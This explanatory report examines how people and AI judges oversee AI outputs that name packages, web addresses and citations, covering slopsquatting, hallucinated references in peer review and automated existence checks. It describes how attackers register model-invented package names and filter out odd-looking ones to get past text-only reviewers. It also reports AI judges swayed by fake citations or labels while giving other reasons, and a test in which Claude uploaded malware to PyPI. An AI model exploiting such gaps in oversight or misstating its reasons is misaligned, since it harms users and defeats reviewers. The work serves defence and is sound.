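# Overseeing AI outputs that point to packages, links, tools and sources the reviewer has not seen

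## What a reader of the output can and cannot know about its targets

AI assistants and coding agents regularly name things outside their own answers, such as a software package to install, a web page to open, a tool to call or a paper to read. A reviewer can find nothing wrong with such an answer even though the thing it names is missing, counterfeit or malicious. The problem is familiar in software security, where attackers have for years published malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones, and in academic publishing, where editors and librarians deal with invented references and websites that impersonate real journals. How well people and automated monitors can oversee such answers depends first on what they can learn about the named things from the text alone.

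One example is a command that circulated in public code from October 2025. A language model had written a batch of instruction files for AI coding agents, at least two of them about upgrading old software projects. One step ran react-codeshift through npx, a tool that fetches a JavaScript package by name and runs it after a single yes-or-no prompt. No package called react-codeshift existed, though the syntax was right, the options followed the pattern of real code-conversion tools, and the name resembled two genuine ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen traced the name to one upload and found copies of the command in 237 code repositories. On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the name and published an empty placeholder under it. From that day the same command fetched whatever Eriksen chose to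 put there. A few downloads a day followed, which Eriksen attributes to agents carrying out the instructions.

In this case, react-codeshift is the *pointer*, the part of an output that names something outside it. The *target* is what the pointer leads to, here whatever npx downloads. An *overseer* is any person or system that judges the output, such as a colleague who approves the file, a rater whose scores train the model, an AI judge or an automated filter. The colleague does a *text-only review* if they read the file and approve it without looking up the name or opening the package.

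### How a name leads to a thing

A package registry is a public store from which one command installs software by name. Python's is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm, and each holds far more packages than any reviewer could know. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on either, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Whoever registers a name first controls what the command installs. This makes hallucinated names, which a model gives for packages that don't exist, useful to attackers. Registering these names to catch people and agents who follow the model's advice is called slopsquatting.

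Web addresses work in a similar way. The Domain Name System translates a domain name into the numeric address of a machine. The holder rents the name and can change the content behind it at any time. If the holder stops paying, a stranger can rent it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web version of slopsquatting in which a coding assistant produces a plausible address for a company's benefits portal and an attacker registers the unowned domain.

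A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication. The publisher registers a web address for it, along with the title, authors and date, and a central resolver forwards readers to that address. If a DOI resolves, that shows somebody registered a record under it, but not that the record is for the paper the AI system described. A scholarly index such as Scopus lists journals and papers that its curators have accepted, and readers take a listing as a sign that a journal is legitimate.

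In each case, someone other than the writer controls what the name leads to and can usually change it without editing the text.

### Four ways a target can be bad

The target may not exist. The package react-codeshift did not exist until January 2026, and some citations refer to papers that nobody wrote. A reviewer can find out by querying the registry or resolving the domain or DOI.

A target can also exist but be the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives a mild example in which a model asked for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files may recommend installing "tabula" instead of tabula-py. PyPI has a package named "tabula", but it formats plain-text tables rather than reading PDFs, and its last release was in November 2012. That mix-up is accidental, but fraudsters also create impostors on purpose, such as hijacked journals, which are websites that take over the title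 and identifying details of a real journal. An existence lookup succeeds in both cases, so the overseer has to compare the target's publisher, history and purpose with an independent account of the intended target, such as the real project's own site.

It is hard to say how common this is among bad recommendations. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran a detector over code from small language models and found that half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI. Probably not all of these were impostors, since the detector flagged them for having thin registry records, and one of them, taskgraph, belongs at least partly to a Mozilla project.

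A target can be genuine and still be harmful, or useless for the purpose. A package from its true author may steal passwords. A real paper in a real journal may report the opposite of the claim it is cited to support. Looking up names and publishers won't catch these problems, so somebody has to open the target and judge its contents.

A good target can change after the overseer approves it. It may now be a different version, or the page may have a new owner. To detect a change, the overseer needs a record of the approved state to compare with the present one. This is usually a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does.

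A single target can move between these conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes a scan by the security firm Pandex of llms.txt files, the plain-text guides that companies publish on their websites for AI agents. The scan found 237 references to packages that had vanished, had moved, did not exist yet or were misspelt. It also found expired domains. A company's domain can start as a good target, lead nowhere after it expires, and become an impostor when a stranger registers it, all without any change to the company's instructions.

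### Why identical text defeats every text-only rule

Let $y$ be everything the overseer reads, and suppose the target is either safe or harmful. A name that matches no existing package counts as safe here, because a failed installation does no damage. A text-only rule is a function $d(y)$ that gives the probability of flagging the output. This probability is 0 or 1 for a strict rule, and somewhere in between for a reviewer who might decide either way. The rule's recall is the share of harmful targets that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of safe targets that it flags.

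Now take one text that can occur in both situations. The rule has only $y$ to go on, and $y$ is the same, so it flags the harmful case with probability $d(y)$ and the safe case with probability $d(y)$. On that pair,

$$\text{recall} = d(y) = \text{false positive rate}.$$

A reviewer who always flags this text catches the harmful target but also blocks the safe one. A reviewer who never flags it allows both targets, and one who decides by coin toss catches the harmful target half the time and blocks the safe one just as often. This is true however clever or careful the reviewer is, so it applies to a tired rater and to an AI judge far more capable than the model it judges.

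Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of belief:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid y)}{P(\text{safe}\mid y)} = \frac{P(y\mid \text{harmful})}{P(y\mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a target is harmful, given the text, equal the odds before anyone reads it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often this text occurs with harmful targets than with safe ones. Reading can change the overseer's estimate only through that ratio. Suppose one recommended package in a thousand is harmful. A text with a ratio of 10 raises the probability to about one in a hundred, and a text with a ratio of 1 leaves it at one in a thousand, however closely the overseer reads. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) applies the theorem to package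 names, but with evidence that text-only review doesn't use, including the registry's response, the existence of similar names and the package's public record.

Suppose an assistant recommends a package name on Monday that nobody has registered, so the installation fails. That night an attacker registers the name and uploads malware, and on Tuesday another user asks the same question and gets the same answer. Nobody retrained the model overnight, so unless it searched the registry, the registration could not have affected its output. The text is therefore equally probable on both days, a ratio of 1, and gives the reader no evidence about whether the name is still unregistered or now leads to malware. The name could plausibly come up again. In tests of 2024 models, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, found that about 45 percent of invented names reappeared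 every time they repeated the prompt.

Checking only whether the name exists does no better on this pair. The name fails the check on Monday, when it is harmless, and passes on Tuesday, when it delivers malware. Hillah and colleagues call this kind of check "structurally blind" once an attacker has taken the name.

People have registered package names that models invented, though seldom as far as anyone has measured. Churilov collected answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had since been registered, and npm had removed one of those packages as malware. Most of the others may be innocent, since Churilov did not inspect their contents and researchers also reserve such names. The dangerous period can be very short. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is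 real* describes a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude uploaded malware to PyPI under an unregistered name that a setup document had mentioned. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in the hour or so before it was gone.

Instructions from a trustworthy author can also point to targets that the author does not control. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report on the llms.txt research according to which 120 of the files, each on a different company's site, pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names, and within an hour a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run their code. An overseer who checked where those instructions came from would have found the vendor's own website, both before and after the researchers registered the names.

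### Where the text does carry information

The result holds for two cases with the same text. Across many outputs the texts differ, and some kinds of text go with bad targets more often than others. There is an exact ceiling on how much this can help. For any text-only rule,

$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|P(y\mid \text{harmful}) - P(y\mid \text{safe})\big|.$$

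The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of texts that accompany harmful and safe targets. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when no text occurs with both kinds of target. The average usefulness of text-only review is therefore an empirical question.

Suppose a reviewer distrusts package names that sound like advertising, and so flags 30 of every 100 harmful packages and 5 of every 100 safe ones. That is well above chance, but only because the reviewer can tell odd names from ordinary ones. If a package with an ordinary name turns malicious overnight, the reviewer approves it both before and after the change.

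Names do seem to give some evidence of whether a package is real. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were a single character edit away from a registered package. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many legitimate packages are also one edit away from another, and its strength depends on how many. When Churilov allowed two edits, 81 of the 104 names matched a registered package, which Churilov considers too many to mean much. Raj and Sahu trained their classifier on eight features of the name and two of the registry record, namely the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to the project's code on GitHub. The two registry features accounted for 82 percent of the classifier's signal, and the eight name features for 18 percent. The test data had at most a dozen invented names per model, so the exact split deserves little trust. It is still plausible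 that most of the information separating good names from bad came from outside the text.

An overseer who can see the request that prompted the answer can also use it to judge how likely a package name is to be invented. In Raj and Sahu's tests, flagged names were rare on routine programming tasks and common on prompts written to bait the model into inventing something. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages on ordinary prompts. An unfamiliar package therefore deserves more suspicion in an answer about an obscure task than in one about reading a spreadsheet. This is only a starting estimate, and it does not help with a popular package whose contents somebody has just replaced.

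An overseer can sometimes spot an invented package name just by reading it, because experienced programmers and language models recognise many real ones. Spracklen and colleagues found that some of the 2024 models, asked to re-examine package names they had made up, identified about 80 percent of them as fictitious. That figure measures recall, and its worth depends on how many real packages the same models would reject. Recognising a name from memory is like looking it up in an old copy of the registry, one that stops at the end of the model's training or at the programmer's last encounter with the package. It can expose a name that did not exist then, but not what somebody has uploaded since.

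Averages also apply only when nobody is choosing the cases. An attacker who wants to get past text-only review can collect the names that models invent, discard the odd-looking ones and register the rest. Churilov estimates that collecting such a list from five models costs about $1,160, and registering the names is free.

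## How reviewers and AI judges fare when they read only the text

Academic peer review has become a large, unplanned test of text-only review. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, authors have submitted more and more manuscripts with references that a language model made up. Moderators, editors and reviewers usually read these manuscripts without looking up the references. Auditors can later check whether each cited work exists and count the made-up ones that got through.

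### What moderators and journals let through

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched scholarly databases for the title of each cited work. Some titles fail to match because software garbled them or because the databases don't cover the work. The rate of failed matches was steady until late 2022, then climbed. Zhao and colleagues count the excess over the old rate as hallucinated references. This method estimates how many references are hallucinated without determining whether any particular one is.

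By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which mostly holds social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections took in 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because the method checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. The rise was larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. This suggests that language models caused the rise, though something else could in principle have done so.

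arXiv's moderators, with some automated help, decide which submissions the site will post. They don't audit reference lists, and yet they turned away papers with invented references far more often than other papers. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2 percent of the references in them were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The likely reason is that invented references come with other faults that a moderator does notice. An author who hasn't checked the references has probably not checked much else.

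Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent references passed moderation. Both results can hold because arXiv rejects only a small share of what it receives. Together they imply, very roughly, that rejected manuscripts contain 6 references for every 100 in accepted ones. Since hallucinated references are 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts, those 6 contribute as many of them as 27 references in accepted manuscripts would. Moderation therefore stops about 27 of every 127 hallucinated references, a recall of 21 percent. It also stops about 6 percent of genuine references because they are in the same manuscripts, and this is its false positive rate. That is better than chance but too weak to use as a filter for references.

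Journals also missed most hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. Reviewers may not have caught all of the other 14.7 percent, because authors also drop references when they revise a paper for unrelated reasons. However, some unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack, and reviewers should not have removed those. The least cited tenth of biomedical journals had clearly more hallucinated references and the most cited tenth clearly fewer, but there was no steady trend between them.

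### Invented references at AI conferences

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a NeurIPS statement that the conference had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. GPTZero, which compiled the list, sells a checking tool, and Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had hired the company to check submissions. But the list prints every reference in full, so anyone can verify it.

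A careful reader could tell that some of these references were wrong without looking them up. Two give the author as "Firstname Lastname", three have arXiv numbers that end in XXXX, and two more are by John Doe and Jane Smith, or John Smith and Jane Doe. It seems that either nobody read those lines with ordinary attention or nobody thought the errors worth mentioning.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) offers a different explanation. Ansari sorted the same 100 references by how they went wrong: 66 were invented from scratch, 27 mixed real and false details, 4 attached a real identifier to the wrong work, and the rest were placeholders or plausible made-up titles. Every reference had more than one kind of flaw, and Ansari argues that this combination defeats several of a reviewer's habits at once, because a reviewer who recognises a name or finds that a link works may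 look no further. This could be true of some cases, but the evidence is thin. Ansari's procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, which almost guaranteed that each would be counted as having more than one flaw. The paper also doesn't compare these references with invented ones that reviewers caught.

Every audit of accepted papers lacks a comparison, because it counts only the invented references that reviewers missed. GPTZero got slightly closer to the review process by scanning 300 papers still under review at ICLR, and published 50 invented references from them. Some of the papers had an average rating of 8 out of 10. Reviewers would presumably have scored them lower if they had noticed the invented references.

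Reviewers do seem to catch some non-existent references. The programme chairs of ACL, the main conference on language technology, reported that reviewers for the 2026 meeting had found many in submissions, and that the organisers rejected those submissions. In a final check of the accepted papers, software and then human experts found more than 100 further papers with the same problem. The share of such papers that reviewers caught can't be calculated without knowing how many they caught, but it was neither zero nor close to 100 percent.

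*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL and two sister conferences and found 295 with at least one hallucinated reference, 20 of them from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Among preprints of submissions to the two 2025 reviewing rounds that fed ACL and EMNLP, 30 and 24 percent had a reference that software couldn't match, compared with about 18 percent of the papers those conferences accepted. Review seems to have filtered out some of these references. I would not lean on this much, because the ACL chairs reported that only a tenth of the accepted papers with an unmatched reference turned out to have a hallucinated one, and that fewer than a fifth of authors had made their submissions public.

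Most of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, in lists with a median length of 39. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented and a reviewer looks up five at random, the chance that the invented one is among them is one in eight.

How common hallucinated references are depends a good deal on the definition. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Some of these papers had won awards. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, audited eight AI and security conferences, including those two, and found a much lower rate.

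| Audit | Papers from 2025 | What counts as a bad reference | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 at NeurIPS | Software finds no match and staff confirm it | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | Title is untraceable or badly wrong | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 at ACL and sister conferences | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 2.6% |
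| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5%, with two or more each |

Much of the gap probably comes from references that give a real title but the wrong authors. Russinovich and colleagues count these, but a title search misses them. Shmatko and colleagues also published only confirmed cases that nobody had reported before, so their figure is a minimum. Not every bad reference comes from an AI system. Xu and colleagues found that 0.89 percent of papers from 2020 to 2024 had a bad reference, more than half the 2025 rate.

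### Not looking and being unable to tell

A reviewer can miss an invented reference by never reading it, or by reading it and finding nothing wrong. The two combine as

$$\text{recall} = \text{share of bad references inspected} \times \text{share recognised on inspection}.$$

If reviewers inspect a quarter of the bad references and recognise 80 percent of those, they catch 20 percent overall. More time and clearer instructions can get reviewers to inspect more references, but can't help them recognise a bad one when nothing in the text shows that it is bad.

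Reviewers seem to miss fake references mostly because they don't check them. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, and of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small and came partly from social media. If anything, people probably overstate their diligence, since 65 of 75 AI users said they always verify AI-generated references, yet 39 of all 94 respondents said they paste in reference data without checking it.

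ICLR's experience in 2026 supports this. Software flagged suspicious references, with many false alarms, and area chairs and programme chairs then checked them by hand, so that at least three people reviewed each flagged paper (ICLR, 2026). The chairs are senior members of the community that supplies the reviewers, and they could determine whether a reference was real once it was flagged and they were free to search.

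It is hard to blame reviewers for not checking every reference. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 flagged references. Reviewers are unpaid, short of time and mainly there to judge the research.

Reading the reference list closely would expose the placeholders but leave many other cases unresolved, because genuine references often contain mistakes too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, but most of the suspicious references it examined were ordinary errors or legitimate variants. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers. The cited work was real, and the mistake apparently came from the citation button on a conference website. A reviewer who rejected every reference that looked slightly off would reject many genuine ones.

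Invented references differ from real ones on average. Zhao and colleagues found that the names on invented references were 22 percent less likely to match any known researcher. Names that did match belonged to people with 69 percent more publications than researchers named on comparable real references. So models tend to attach fake titles either to names that match no known researcher or to famous people. This pattern is clear across millions of references, but it helps a reviewer very little in judging a single one, because real papers by famous people are also cited most.

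Older experiments show how much reviewers miss when the evidence is in front of them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors of method in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training barely helped. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) gave a fictitious manuscript to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, and 68 percent did not realise that its results didn't support its conclusions.

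Reviewers could have spotted these errors through careful reading and some knowledge of research methods, without consulting a database. The scores may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. Still, given these scores, telling reviewers to read the reference list probably would not be enough, even to catch invented references that are detectable from the text alone.

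### People judging AI answers

Readers of a chatbot's answer have less training than a peer reviewer and less reason to be suspicious. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 303 people to test how citations affect trust. Each participant asked a website ten questions of their own, received short answers from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either the top search results for the answer or random web addresses taken from other participants' questions.

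Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but still more than answers with none.

Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw its web address only when they moved the mouse over it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10 percent. In the rest, valid and random citations looked identical. The lower trust in random citations must therefore come from the answers people checked, from people who had become wary after checking an earlier one, or from chance differences between the groups.

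When participants looked at the address of a random citation, they no longer seemed to trust the answer more for having one. They rated those answers 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference well within chance. This is only weak evidence that a glance at the address undoes misplaced trust. There were few such cases, and the people who checked may have been those who already doubted the answer, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result.

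The same weakness appears outside the laboratory. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two anonymous AI answers to their own question, both usually from models with web search. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

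Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two AI models, $x$ is the difference between their answers on some feature, measured on a normalised scale, and $\beta$ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on citations would win about 55 percent of the time.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant ones 0.273. In the same example, these weights give win rates of 57.1 and 56.8 percent, which are practically the same. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

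These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in ways the analysis doesn't capture. An irrelevant citation here usually leads to a real page, so checking that the page exists wouldn't catch the problem. But if voters had been opening the pages, they would probably have preferred citations that supported the claim. A developer who trained a model on such votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as useful ones.

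### AI judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and a judge without search or other tools can review only the text. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested whether invented references sway such judges by adding them to one of two answers without changing its substance. Some AI judges switched their preference to that answer, and the researchers then used this and similar weaknesses to manipulate verdicts.

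A plain label can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with a sentence stating each text's origin. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 62 percent of the time when it was credited to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the dates were reversed. For Gemini, the date figures were 58 and 42 percent.

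The study used only 100 pairs per condition, so its smaller effects, of three or four points, could be noise. A judge can be right to trust an expert more if it has good reason to believe the label, but anyone can write a label, including the model under review. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations. They justified each choice by qualities such as clarity or completeness, so a person auditing the explanations would have had no sign that a label had changed the decision.

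Both judges are much less capable than current models. Newer judges may be harder to sway, but they still can't use a clue that isn't in the text.

A judge may do better when asked only whether a thing exists. Some of the 2024 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could identify most of the packages they had invented from the name alone. They could have used the same information when writing the original answer, but they recommended the packages anyway. Like a reviewer who never reads the reference list, they seem to have used the available information only when a separate question called for it.

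AI judges that catch forged citations can also raise many false alarms. The technology news site The Decoder reported a test in which GPT-5.2, a more recent model, detected many forged citations but also flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. If a paper had 40 references and one was made up, a judge with that error rate, whatever tools it had, would flag nearly 20 genuine references along with the fake.

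## Checking that a package, address or cited work exists

A program can usually check in a second or two whether a package, web page or paper exists, by querying the registry, server or database that would hold it. Most errors occur when the checker extracts the wrong string from the AI's output or when somebody infers too much from the query result.

### Looking up a package

AI answers name packages in install commands, such as pip install or npm install, and in import statements, which load an installed package into a program. Churilov's test of five models gives the most carefully checked recent rates. Churilov used pattern matching to find the install commands and a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, to find the imports. Churilov counted an import of one part of a package as a mention of the whole package.

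Any such extractor misses some names. This one took only the first package after pip install and ignored install commands from tools other than pip and npm, so it would have missed the npx command that spread react-codeshift. These gaps do little harm in a study, but an overseer protecting a real system has to cover every command its agents can run.

Extractors also pick up words that aren't packages. Schipper searched a month of transcripts from a personal set of coding agents for install commands, and the first version of the script also collected "installation", "both" and "binaries" from ordinary sentences. All three names exist in the registries. npm holds about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so looking up a wrongly extracted word often won't reveal the mistake.

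The checker should then normalise the names. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so Flask_Login and flask-login are one package. A checker that compares the raw strings may report the package as missing. The checker should also discard file paths, placeholders, modules that come with the programming language, and strings that break the registry's naming rules. A name with a space in it, for example, is an error, but an attacker cannot exploit it because nobody can register it.

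The checker then queries the registry, which returns status code 200 if the name exists and 404 if it doesn't. Any other result, such as a timeout, should count as unknown, because recording it as absent creates false alarms and recording it as present lets unchecked names through. Churilov queried each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart on 7 and 8 November 2026, and called a name absent only if all four lookups agreed. None of the 14,821 requests hit a server error or rate limit, so a simpler check would probably have worked nearly as well that weekend.

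A study of models also has to check whether each package existed when the model named it, by comparing the package's creation date with the time of the answer. Churilov collected the answers in April, so a package that somebody created in July still counts as an invention. Someone about to run an install command needs the package's current status instead, because the command fetches whatever is there today.

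A name missing from the registries isn't always invented. Schipper's agents proposed only one name that the registries lacked, and it was Schipper's own unpublished tool. Companies have many private packages like this, so a checker needs a list of them. Private names also carry a risk, since a researcher showed in 2021 that a package manager may instead fetch a stranger's public package with the same name.

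### How often models invent package names

Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and got 199,840 answers in total. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package mentions were hallucinated.

| Model | Package mentions that are hallucinated | Answers with at least one | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
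| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. The kind of question mattered more than the choice of model. Hallucinated names made up 2 to 3 percent of mentions for questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and about 5 percent for questions that a language model had written. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

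The first three versions of the paper gave higher rates, 4.6 to 6.1 percent, which the November 2026 version replaces. Rechecking removed 296 of the 1,394 supposed hallucinations counted for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 189 of them, the model had correctly imported a real package whose import name differs from its package name. Programmers install the image library Pillow, for example, but import it as PIL. Another 51 were packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the older lists Churilov first used. Most of the rest were strings that no registry would accept as package names.

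Churilov removed the import names using a published table that matches about 1,157 of them to their packages, but kept a name if it also appeared in an install command, because pip install fetches exactly the name in the command.

Some false alarms probably remain, because the table covers only common Python packages and JavaScript has the same problem. Schipper points out that @ember/service and three similar names have no npm entry but are valid imports from a larger package, ember-source. The new figures still count 148 mentions of names like these as hallucinated, about 2 percent of the total, and some of them may be correct code. Other biases push the rates down. For example, the questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training.

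The questions come from the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 percent of the package names from commercial models were hallucinated, compared with 21.7 percent from open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names in total. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 percent, about the same as the best in the 2026 test. So commercial models barely improved on this task, and the large change was in open models. The finding about open models rests on a single one, DeepSeek V3.2, and Churilov warns that smaller ones may still do as badly as in 2024. The comparison between the two years is also loose, because Spracklen and colleagues additionally asked the models to list the packages their code needed and to recommend others, which gives a model more chances to invent something.

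Rates also depend on whether the user has already named something that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user on a deadline asked for help with a non-existent npm package, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it were real. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in that study described another non-existent package as a Microsoft library, which gives the reader a false reason not to check. Raj and Sahu got a much better result with ten similar prompts. Their model recommended only one of the ten invented packages by name, replaced six with real packages and switched to a similar name for the other three. Neither test is large enough to give a general rate, but both suggest checking names that came from the user as well as those that came from the model.

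None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Churilov tested them without tools. A coding agent that can query the registry before recommending a package should do better.

### Looking up a web address

If nobody has registered the domain in a web address, a stranger can register it and publish anything there. If the domain is registered and only the page is missing, usually only the site's owner can create that page. A checker should therefore look up the domain's registration as well as request the page.

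*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a tool that requests the linked page and, if the server returns a 404, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there is a copy, the page has gone offline; otherwise it probably never existed. In a test of ten search-equipped models and research agents from 2025 or earlier, 5 to 18 percent of the links failed, and 3 to 13 percent had no archived copy either. These systems evidently invented addresses even with access to search. Rao and colleagues suspect that some blend the addresses of several pages they have retrieved.

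The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but counting such pages makes the figures too high.

Many lookups are inconclusive because sites block automated visitors or put pages behind a paywall. When Rao and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 use the tool to correct its own links, the share that failed fell from 4.9 to 0.8 percent, but the tool returned "unknown" for another 20 percent. When the team used a real browser to open 600 unknown links from the three models they tested, 11 percent did not work. If that rate holds for Claude's unknown links, the share of all its links that failed was about 3 percent.

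The unknown group also contains the most dangerous kind of link, one to a domain that nobody has registered. Such a link returns no status code, only a failed connection, and the tool groups failed connections with slow or blocked sites. A separate registration lookup would identify the unregistered domains.

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025) tested the login addresses that language models give. The security company asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now several generations old, where to log in to 50 brands, using plain wording that a user who had lost a bookmark might choose. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

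Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the model gave it, so they don't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives the correct address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of the domains it gave are wrong, but only 1 percent of its answers are. The test does show that there are plausible wrong domains for attackers to find, though not how many. Parked and inactive domains usually have owners, and only the unregistered ones are available to register.

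An existence check would flag at most the 28 unregistered, parked or inactive domains. It would miss the five that belong to other businesses, and probably some of the parked ones, because a parked domain often shows a page of advertisements.

### Looking up a cited work

A reference usually gives a title, authors, a journal or conference, a year and sometimes an identifier such as a DOI. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. A thorough checker resolves the identifier and compares the resulting record with the reference. If there is no identifier, or the record doesn't match the reference, it searches several databases for the title. It then compares the authors, venue and year, and refers anything still unclear to a person.

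Titles seldom match character for character, so the checker needs a measure of similarity. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used a standard one from the Python language:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches the two titles share, and $T$ is the total number of characters in both titles. They treated a score of 0.90 or more as a possible match. Two 60-character titles reach that score if 54 characters agree. Titles that differ only by a typing error can reach it, but so can the titles of part one and part two of a study, so they reviewed every possible match by hand.

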